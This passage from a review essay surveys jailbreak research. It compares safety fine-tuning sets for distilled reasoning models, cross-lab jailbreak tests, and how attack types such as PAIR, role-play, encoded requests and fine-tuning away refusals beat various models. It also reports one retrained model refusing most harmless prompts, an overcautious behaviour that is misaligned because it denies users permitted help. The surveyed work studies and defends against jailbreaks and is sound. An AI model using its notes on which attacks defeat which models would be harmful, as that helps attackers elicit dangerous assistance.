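The results with empty traces are harder to explain. Training on them did not make R1-7B more robust, although short answers had worked very well in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. One difference is that the harmless examples here still had traces. R1-7B may have kept thinking before answering, and a fixed refusal after an empty trace would not have taught it what to think about. The same examples worked on Qwen3-14B, possibly because it has an option to skip thinking, but they greatly reduced its programming ability.

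### Does the text of the rules help?

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, came closer to OpenAI's method. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm, based on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They then gave R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with the relevant policy, and collected its traces and answers. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers chose a varied set of 1,000 from these.

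Wang, Tu and colleagues left the policies out of the training examples, as in deliberative alignment, but did no reinforcement learning afterward. They fine-tuned five distilled models and measured safety rates with Llama-Guard.

| Model | StrongREJECT, before | After | WildJailbreak, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 18.2% | 93.3% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| R1-7B | 36.1% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 87.6% |
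| R1-8B | 59.1% | 100% | 53.2% | 92.8% |
| R1-14B | 68.4% | 100% | 60.0% | 92.8% |
| R1-32B | 74.1% | 100% | 58.4% | 93.6% |

Training on SafeChain's full 40,000 examples brought R1-7B to only 69.2% on WildJailbreak in the same study. A thousand well-chosen examples therefore raised the score much more than a set 40 times as large. Selection accounted for a good part of the difference, because 1,000 policy-based examples that GPT-4o had graded lower brought R1-7B to just 74.0%.

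When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained on the answers alone, without the traces, R1-7B's average safety rate over four suites fell from 93.3% to 79.2%, and R1-1.5B's from 90.3% to 54.1%. Chat models did better without the traces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, reached 97.7% without them and 91.4% with them. So safety traces are most useful for training models that will write a trace anyway, and they aren't a better way to teach refusals in general.

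STAR-1 did not test traces without policies, so it can't show what the policies added. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, left policies out because they had noticed that R1, when given them, sometimes reasoned that a harmful request belonged in a more lenient category and then answered it. They chose requests that clearly deserved a refusal and told R1 to refuse once it identified a risk. This produced 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreaks.

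Distilled models retrained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to plain StrongREJECT questions. Under the PAIR attack, retraining lowered the average StrongREJECT score (lower is better) from 0.73 to 0.27 for R1-32B and from 0.61 to 0.11 for R1-7B. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which the researchers tested without retraining, scored 0.04 on the plain questions but 0.75 under PAIR, about the same as the original R1-32B.

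A model can therefore get much safer on these suites without learning the text of any rules. But the suites consist mostly of requests that any sensible policy would forbid. Rules should help more with borderline cases. RealSafe's simpler training did poorly on these, with the retrained R1-7B refusing almost 89% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

### Changing the order of thoughts

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, attribute harmful answers to habits that models pick up from mathematics and programming. A distilled R1 model typically restates the problem and starts solving it, even if it can identify the request as harmful. Their training set, AltTrain, inserts a decision between these two steps. Each trace restates the request in one sentence, judges whether it is harmful in the next, and then either stops or continues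 with R1's normal reasoning.

The set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, drawn at random from SafeChain. In and colleagues compared it with the other training sets on six collections of plain and jailbroken requests. They used a panel of language models to classify whether each response complied with the harmful request. The table gives average compliance rates, so lower is better.

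| Training data | Examples | R1-7B | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 82.2% | 83.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 70.3% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 72.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 21.3% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| AltTrain | 1,000 | 14.3% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| One-sentence trace and a refusal | 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% | 11.5% | 6.7% |

This is the best available comparison of the training sets because the models, attacks and judge are the same in every row. Choosing different safety examples changed R1-7B's compliance rate by up to 75 points. The gap between R1 and o1 in DeepSeek's jailbreak test was 74 points. The two tests are too different to compare closely, but differences in safety training can produce a gap of that size.

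In the bottom row, a single sentence in which the model decides not to answer worked about as well as AltTrain's three steps and better than STAR-1's policy-based reasoning. AltTrain's main advantage over the one-sentence traces is that its models kept more of their other abilities.

In and colleagues argue that SafeChain failed because its traces keep R1's original structure, but another of their experiments suggests a simpler cause: too many long, harmless examples. When they used 500 harmless examples instead of 100, with the same structure, compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.3% to 73.4% for R1-7B and from 4.8% to 73.8% for R1-8B. Harmless examples contain R1's full reasoning and are much longer than the refusals, so the model may learn less from the refusals. More than half of SafeChain's examples are harmless. The GPT-3.5 set had the same mix and still worked, but its answers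 to harmless requests contained no long traces.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the judge. In Wang, Tu and colleagues' study, Llama-Guard rated 12.4% of the responses from STAR-1's R1-7B on WildJailbreak unsafe. The panel used by In and colleagues found that a model with the same training complied 52.4% of the time. The panel is stricter because a response can comply with a jailbreak without containing anything that Llama-Guard rates unsafe. STAR-1 beat SafeChain by a wide margin under both judges, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either percentage.

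#### One changed token

Some of these gains may come from changing how a trace begins rather than from teaching the model much about safety. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) left R1-8B's weights unchanged and made one small change to its internal activity at the third token of the trace. On 273 plain StrongREJECT questions, the share of responses with a safe trace and a safe answer rose from 29% to 82%. A filter that applied the change only to suspicious requests kept refusals of ordinary requests at about 5%.

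About 98% of the improvement came from the next token the model wrote. When the researchers swapped in only that token, the result was nearly the same. R1-8B could evidently already produce a safe response to most of these questions and needed only a different start. This agrees with the earlier finding that the first sentence of its trace often determines whether it refuses. REACT's test did not include jailbreaks, which may be harder to counter with such a small change.

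### Reproducing deliberative alignment in chat models

Some researchers have taught safety reasoning to chat models instead. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 4,994 harmful requests in slang, in dialect or with persuasive backgrounds. Each training response summarizes what the user wants, names the kinds of harm involved and then refuses. The researchers added harmless requests in the same format so that the models would not learn to refuse everything.

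After safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct had reported attack success rates close to zero across 26 types of attack. Both models could already refuse many requests before this training, and neither tended to work through problems at length as R1 does, so they were easier starting points than a distilled R1 model.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* describes a fuller reproduction of OpenAI's procedure. Seven open reasoning models, six distilled R1 models and one QwQ model, wrote policy-based traces for the 41,000 requests behind STAR-1. The researchers filtered the traces, used them to fine-tune six chat models with up to 14 billion parameters, and then applied reinforcement learning. On a set of AdvBench requests, fine-tuning cut the PAIR attack's success rate from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 88% to 68% for the much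 smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Traces from larger or safer reasoning models did not always produce safer chat models.

The retrained models were also inconsistent. For many of the prompts on which a model failed, more than half of eight new responses were safe. The researchers suspected that the failures were remnants of the original chat model, and checked by comparing the two models' predictions for each token of a response. If $t_l$ is token $l$ of a prompt and response with $L$ tokens in total, the average difference is

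$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{retrained}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions diverge. Unsafe responses had a lower average than safe ones. When a retrained model gave a harmful answer, it was writing more like its former self.

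The researchers then used this to choose among eight responses to each prompt, keeping the one for which the model's internal activity least resembled the original model's. On average, this reduced the attack success rate by 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. The method also worked after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behavior either.

The same result could have a less interesting explanation. Training taught the models to write refusals that discuss policy, which the original models never did, so their safe responses would look unlike the original models' responses whatever caused the unsafe ones. Under either explanation, the retrained models could still give the old answers, and an attacker who can send a prompt repeatedly has a good chance of getting one.

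### OpenAI's open-weight models

If open weights themselves caused R1's poor scores, an open-weight model from OpenAI should score poorly too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, released that August with visible reasoning traces. OpenAI trained them with deliberative alignment and reinforcement learning similar to o3's. It also removed some hazardous material from their pretraining data, especially material about biological weapons.

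In OpenAI's own tests, both models resisted StrongREJECT's jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI also trained with deliberative alignment. A model with open weights can therefore resist these older jailbreaks about as well as a closed one. But both models were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

That should not be surprising, because publishing the weights does not change how a model responds to a prompt. But OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and notes that developers may have to add safeguards that OpenAI's own service would otherwise provide. Wang, Tu and colleagues needed only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse, and someone with similar equipment could train a model to stop refusing.

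To test what gpt-oss-120b could do without its refusals, OpenAI fine-tuned it for dangerous work in biology and hacking. It concluded that the resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The test did not measure how well the refusals would have held up.

Testers can run the gpt-oss models themselves to rule out help from an external filter, which they can't do with o1. But they can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment by comparing gpt-oss with R1, because the models also differ in pretraining data, size and reasoning training. OpenAI did not release a version of gpt-oss without deliberative alignment for comparison.

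### From small models to R1 and o1

All the retraining experiments on R1-type models used distilled versions with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. The distilled models were never trained with R1's safety reward and had much more room to improve than R1 on plain requests. STAR-1's average safety gain shrank from 54.5 points for R1-1.5B to 27.7 for R1-32B, mainly because the larger models started out safer.

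The gain on jailbreaks did not shrink with model size. STAR-1 raised WildJailbreak safety rates by 32 to 40 points at every size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. R1's rate of 62.8% was close to those of the larger distilled models before retraining, so R1 probably has similar room to improve.

R1 also wrote the safe traces in STAR-1 and RealSafe. It could recognize a harmful request, explain the problem and refuse when researchers told it to, so suitable training could probably make this its normal behavior. R1 had difficulty earning full marks from GPT-4o, however, so that training may not work perfectly.

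The findings may not carry over as well to reasoning models from other families. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), STAR-1 helped a distilled R1 model more than it helped Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, a small IBM model. Granite was safer than the R1 model at the start but less safe after both had trained on the same examples. This is probably because R1 generated STAR-1's traces, so they match how its distilled models already reason. *Beyond SFT* recommends reinforcement learning instead, since it lets each model learn from its own traces.

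OpenAI's procedure for o1 had this advantage. The experiments on distilled models show that learning the text of a policy is only one of several ways to do well on the same test suites, but they don't show what produced o1's scores. The stronger evidence that o1 learned something more is that it refused harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones that looked similar. Several of the retrained models lost that balance.

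## Do good scores on old attacks predict resistance to new ones?

Training on a thousand examples brought distilled R1 models close to a perfect score on questions that many of them had failed. A high score can therefore take little training to achieve, and it may not last once the attacks change. Since early 2025, the broad ranking of developers has held up, with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still resisting jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's. But a model's score was a poor guide to how it would do against a different kind of attack.

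### Why a suite gives only a lower bound

Let $S$ be the jailbreaks in a suite and $A$ all the jailbreaks an attacker could write, including those in $S$. If $a(y)$ is the harmful request $y$ wrapped in jailbreak $a$, $f$ gives the model's response and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a harmful answer, then

$$\max_{a \in A} c\big(f(a(y)), y\big) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in S} c\big(f(a(y)), y\big).$$

A model that resists every jailbreak in a suite may still be vulnerable to one outside it, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is safe. A successful jailbreak does prove that the model is vulnerable, but only if the judge scored the response correctly.

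The bound may be far too low if the developer trained the model on published attacks. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to show an example. It compares older OpenAI chat models with distilled R1 models on HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks written by people | Persuasive rewording | Automated search |
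|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 15.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.8% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7% |
| R1-7B | 40.9% | 39.1% | 20.6% | 50.9% |
| R1-32B | 40.0% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 52.8% |

The November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a third of the plain requests but only 3% of those wrapped in jailbreaks written by people. Most likely, OpenAI had trained it to recognize these jailbreaks, many of which were circulating online, without making it much better at recognizing harmful requests. Automated attacks still worked almost half the time.

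Training a model on known attacks is sensible because it stops people from reusing them. But a later test with the same attacks then measures how well that training worked, and reveals little about the model's resistance to attacks the developer had not seen.

Attackers can also adapt to the model they are attacking, as OpenAI's automated attacker did when it got past o1-preview and o1-mini within a few attempts. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at the reasoning itself later succeeded against o1-class models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, recommends adaptive evaluations because red-teaming can find new weaknesses in systems that withstand known attacks. Its recommendation was about hijacked AI agents, but the reasoning applies equally to jailbreaks.

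### Rankings change with the type of attack

On jailbreaks written by people, R1-32B failed about 16 times as often as GPT-4 Turbo. Under the automated search, GPT-4 Turbo lost that lead and did slightly worse than R1-32B. The five-point gap could be due to chance, because the distilled models' percentages are consistent with a set of only 320 requests.

Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's models have some resistance to automated attacks. That seems generous, since the search succeeded about half the time on most of them. The study included neither R1 nor o1, so it can't show how they compare. The table above omits its figures for some other attacks, which are doubtful because two attacks have identical success rates on both versions of GPT-4.

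Comparing reasoning models with chat models shows even larger reversals. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tested three pairs of models with 35 probes, each a set of prompts for one attack. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the chat models. These averages are close, but they combine big differences in both directions. In the table, the chat model comes first in each pair, and lower numbers are better.

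| Attack type (number of probes) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Nemotron 49B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks (17) | 26.0% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Prompt injection (6) | 52.0% | 52.6% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Malware requests (4) | 89.5% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Malicious web scripts (4) | 37.2% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 1.1% |
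| Terminal control codes (2) | 59.2% | 55.2% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Automated search (1) | 3.7% | 81.5% | 40.7% | 81.5% | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial suffix (1) | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 23.1% | 0.0% |

R1 was safer than V3 on malware requests and malicious web scripts but failed 22 times as often under the automated search. The search results are consistent with 22 successful attacks in 27 responses on R1 and one in 27 on V3. The gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single probe, so another automated attack might give a different result.

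Whether R1 or V3 looks safer overall depends on how the attacks are weighted. Krishna and colleagues averaged over all the probes, almost half of which were role-play jailbreaks, and got 34.9% for R1 and 39.1% for V3. Weighting the seven attack types equally gives 46.7% for R1 and 38.2% for V3. The earlier disagreement between studies about which model is easier to jailbreak may have a similar cause.

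Reasoning doesn't always make a model more vulnerable to automated attacks. Nemotron, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3, resisted both the search and the suffix attack better than the original. One of the study's three researchers works at Nvidia. The comparisons between reasoning and chat models are also imperfect, because Nemotron is smaller than its chat counterpart and the study gives QwQ-32B the preview's release date, so it is unclear which version of QwQ the researchers tested.

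Changing the judge also alters the results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored eight attacks on three models with three judging procedures, and the average success rate was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% depending on the procedure. The attack that ranked first under one procedure, at 52.7%, succeeded 6.7% of the time under another. The order of the three models stayed the same. With so few models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that changing the judge may affect a ranking of models less than changing the attack does.

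### Did the early ranking last?

R1's successors remained easy to jailbreak. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of R1, its updated version R1-0528, and the later DeepSeek-V3.1. R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but the update had not fixed the weakness that DeepSeek's own test of R1 had revealed.

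The US government has an interest in this comparison. CAISI's announcement quotes the commerce secretary, who calls the report proof that "American AI dominates". But the result for R1-0528 is close to the 86% that DeepSeek itself measured for R1, so political bias is unlikely to explain it.

Part of the gap could still come from external filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That can't be right for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the four US models, because their weights are closed. The other two were GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. A separate score for gpt-oss would allow a fairer comparison with R1, because CAISI could run both without filters.

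#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) provides the clearest case of a good score that did not predict resistance to jailbreaks. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but with jailbreaks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

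One of the three attacks was a public jailbreak made for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro every time without changes. The other two succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the slowest of the three took an attacker about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not the useless kind that StrongREJECT's judge was designed to catch.

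R1 had given unsafe responses to a quarter of DeepSeek's plain questions. The two sets of questions differ, but DeepSeek seems to have made great progress on direct requests and almost none on jailbreaks. V4-Pro would have scored perfectly on a suite of plain requests, but adding the V3.2 jailbreak would have revealed the weakness. Old attacks can therefore still be informative when a model fails them.

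Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter DeepSeek applied there did not stop the attacks. DeepSeek's filter had caught most jailbreaks of R1, but the company may not use the same filter on every service. FAR.AI does not report the number of requests and tested no other company's model for comparison.

#### A more robust open-weight model

Not every Chinese or open-weight model shares DeepSeek's record. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights in June. For each model it tested, CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks and combined it with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 complied with only a small share of the requests, with or without the jailbreak, even though it had no external filter. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

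CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But the model refused none of the ten agentic tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing software exploits and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

Another reason CAISI describes its results as a lower bound is that prompt-only tests do not measure how easily someone could remove an open-weight model's refusals by changing its weights.

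#### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The early tests did not clearly rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's. In August 2025, the two companies published tests of each other's models, for which each had relaxed some of its own external safeguards.

OpenAI tested models on 60 StrongREJECT questions, each with about 20 jailbreak variations. The reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) all resisted most of the attacks, while the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of that gap. The automatic grader often marked a response as harmful when the model had tactfully steered the user toward something acceptable, and the Claude models steered users this way more often. The correction is credible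 because OpenAI had no incentive to play down its own lead.

Models with similar scores also had different weaknesses. The Claude models were most vulnerable to one simple kind of rewording, which o3 usually resisted. Most of o3's failures involved encoded requests, rare languages or combinations of attacks. Several famous older jailbreaks had largely stopped working on Claude. In the test where users try to get a math tutor to reveal an answer, o3 was more likely to reveal it after appeals to authority, and Sonnet 4 after claims that the rules had changed. An attacker who knew which model they faced could choose the attacks most likely to work on it, a risk that an average over all the attacks would not show.

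### What has replaced the old suites

By mid-2025, o3 had scored 0.97 on OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT, which left little room for the test to separate the best models. OpenAI still used StrongREJECT's jailbreaks to test gpt-oss that August. A year later, the jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used two other tests instead.

The first is still a fixed set of prompts, but attacker models wrote them with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI tested the models without the filters it uses in its products. The table gives refusal rates, so higher is better. The last column gives the lowest rate Astra could have had on the unfamiliar attacker's prompts, assuming it refused all the others.

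| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's minimum on the unfamiliar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

OpenAI does not report the two halves separately, but Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacker's prompts in every category. Its training therefore did more than teach it to recognize particular attacks. However, the prompts were written to defeat Astra's predecessors, so GPT-5.6 Sol scores worse than it would on ordinary jailbreaks, and Astra may score better than it would against an attacker who had studied it.

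The second test addresses that problem with attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of $n$ attempts. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of working, the model's success rate would be

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that withstands 98% of single attempts would withstand all of 50 attempts only about 36% of the time. The second figure is much closer to what a persistent attacker faces than an average over a test suite is. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this test too, even though the attackers differed considerably from those in its training.

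Anthropic has also broadened its testing. It evaluated Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, on malicious uses of agents that write code or operate a computer, and on prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to misuse overall than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more vulnerable to two kinds of attack. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated jailbreaks by severity and found no evidence of a critical one. It also relies on classifiers outside the model, which block some harmless requests too.

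Old jailbreaks are still useful for checking that a new model has not become vulnerable again to attacks its developer has already dealt with. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra with its safeguards in place and found no material regressions. In the same round of testing, OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. It added protections against them.
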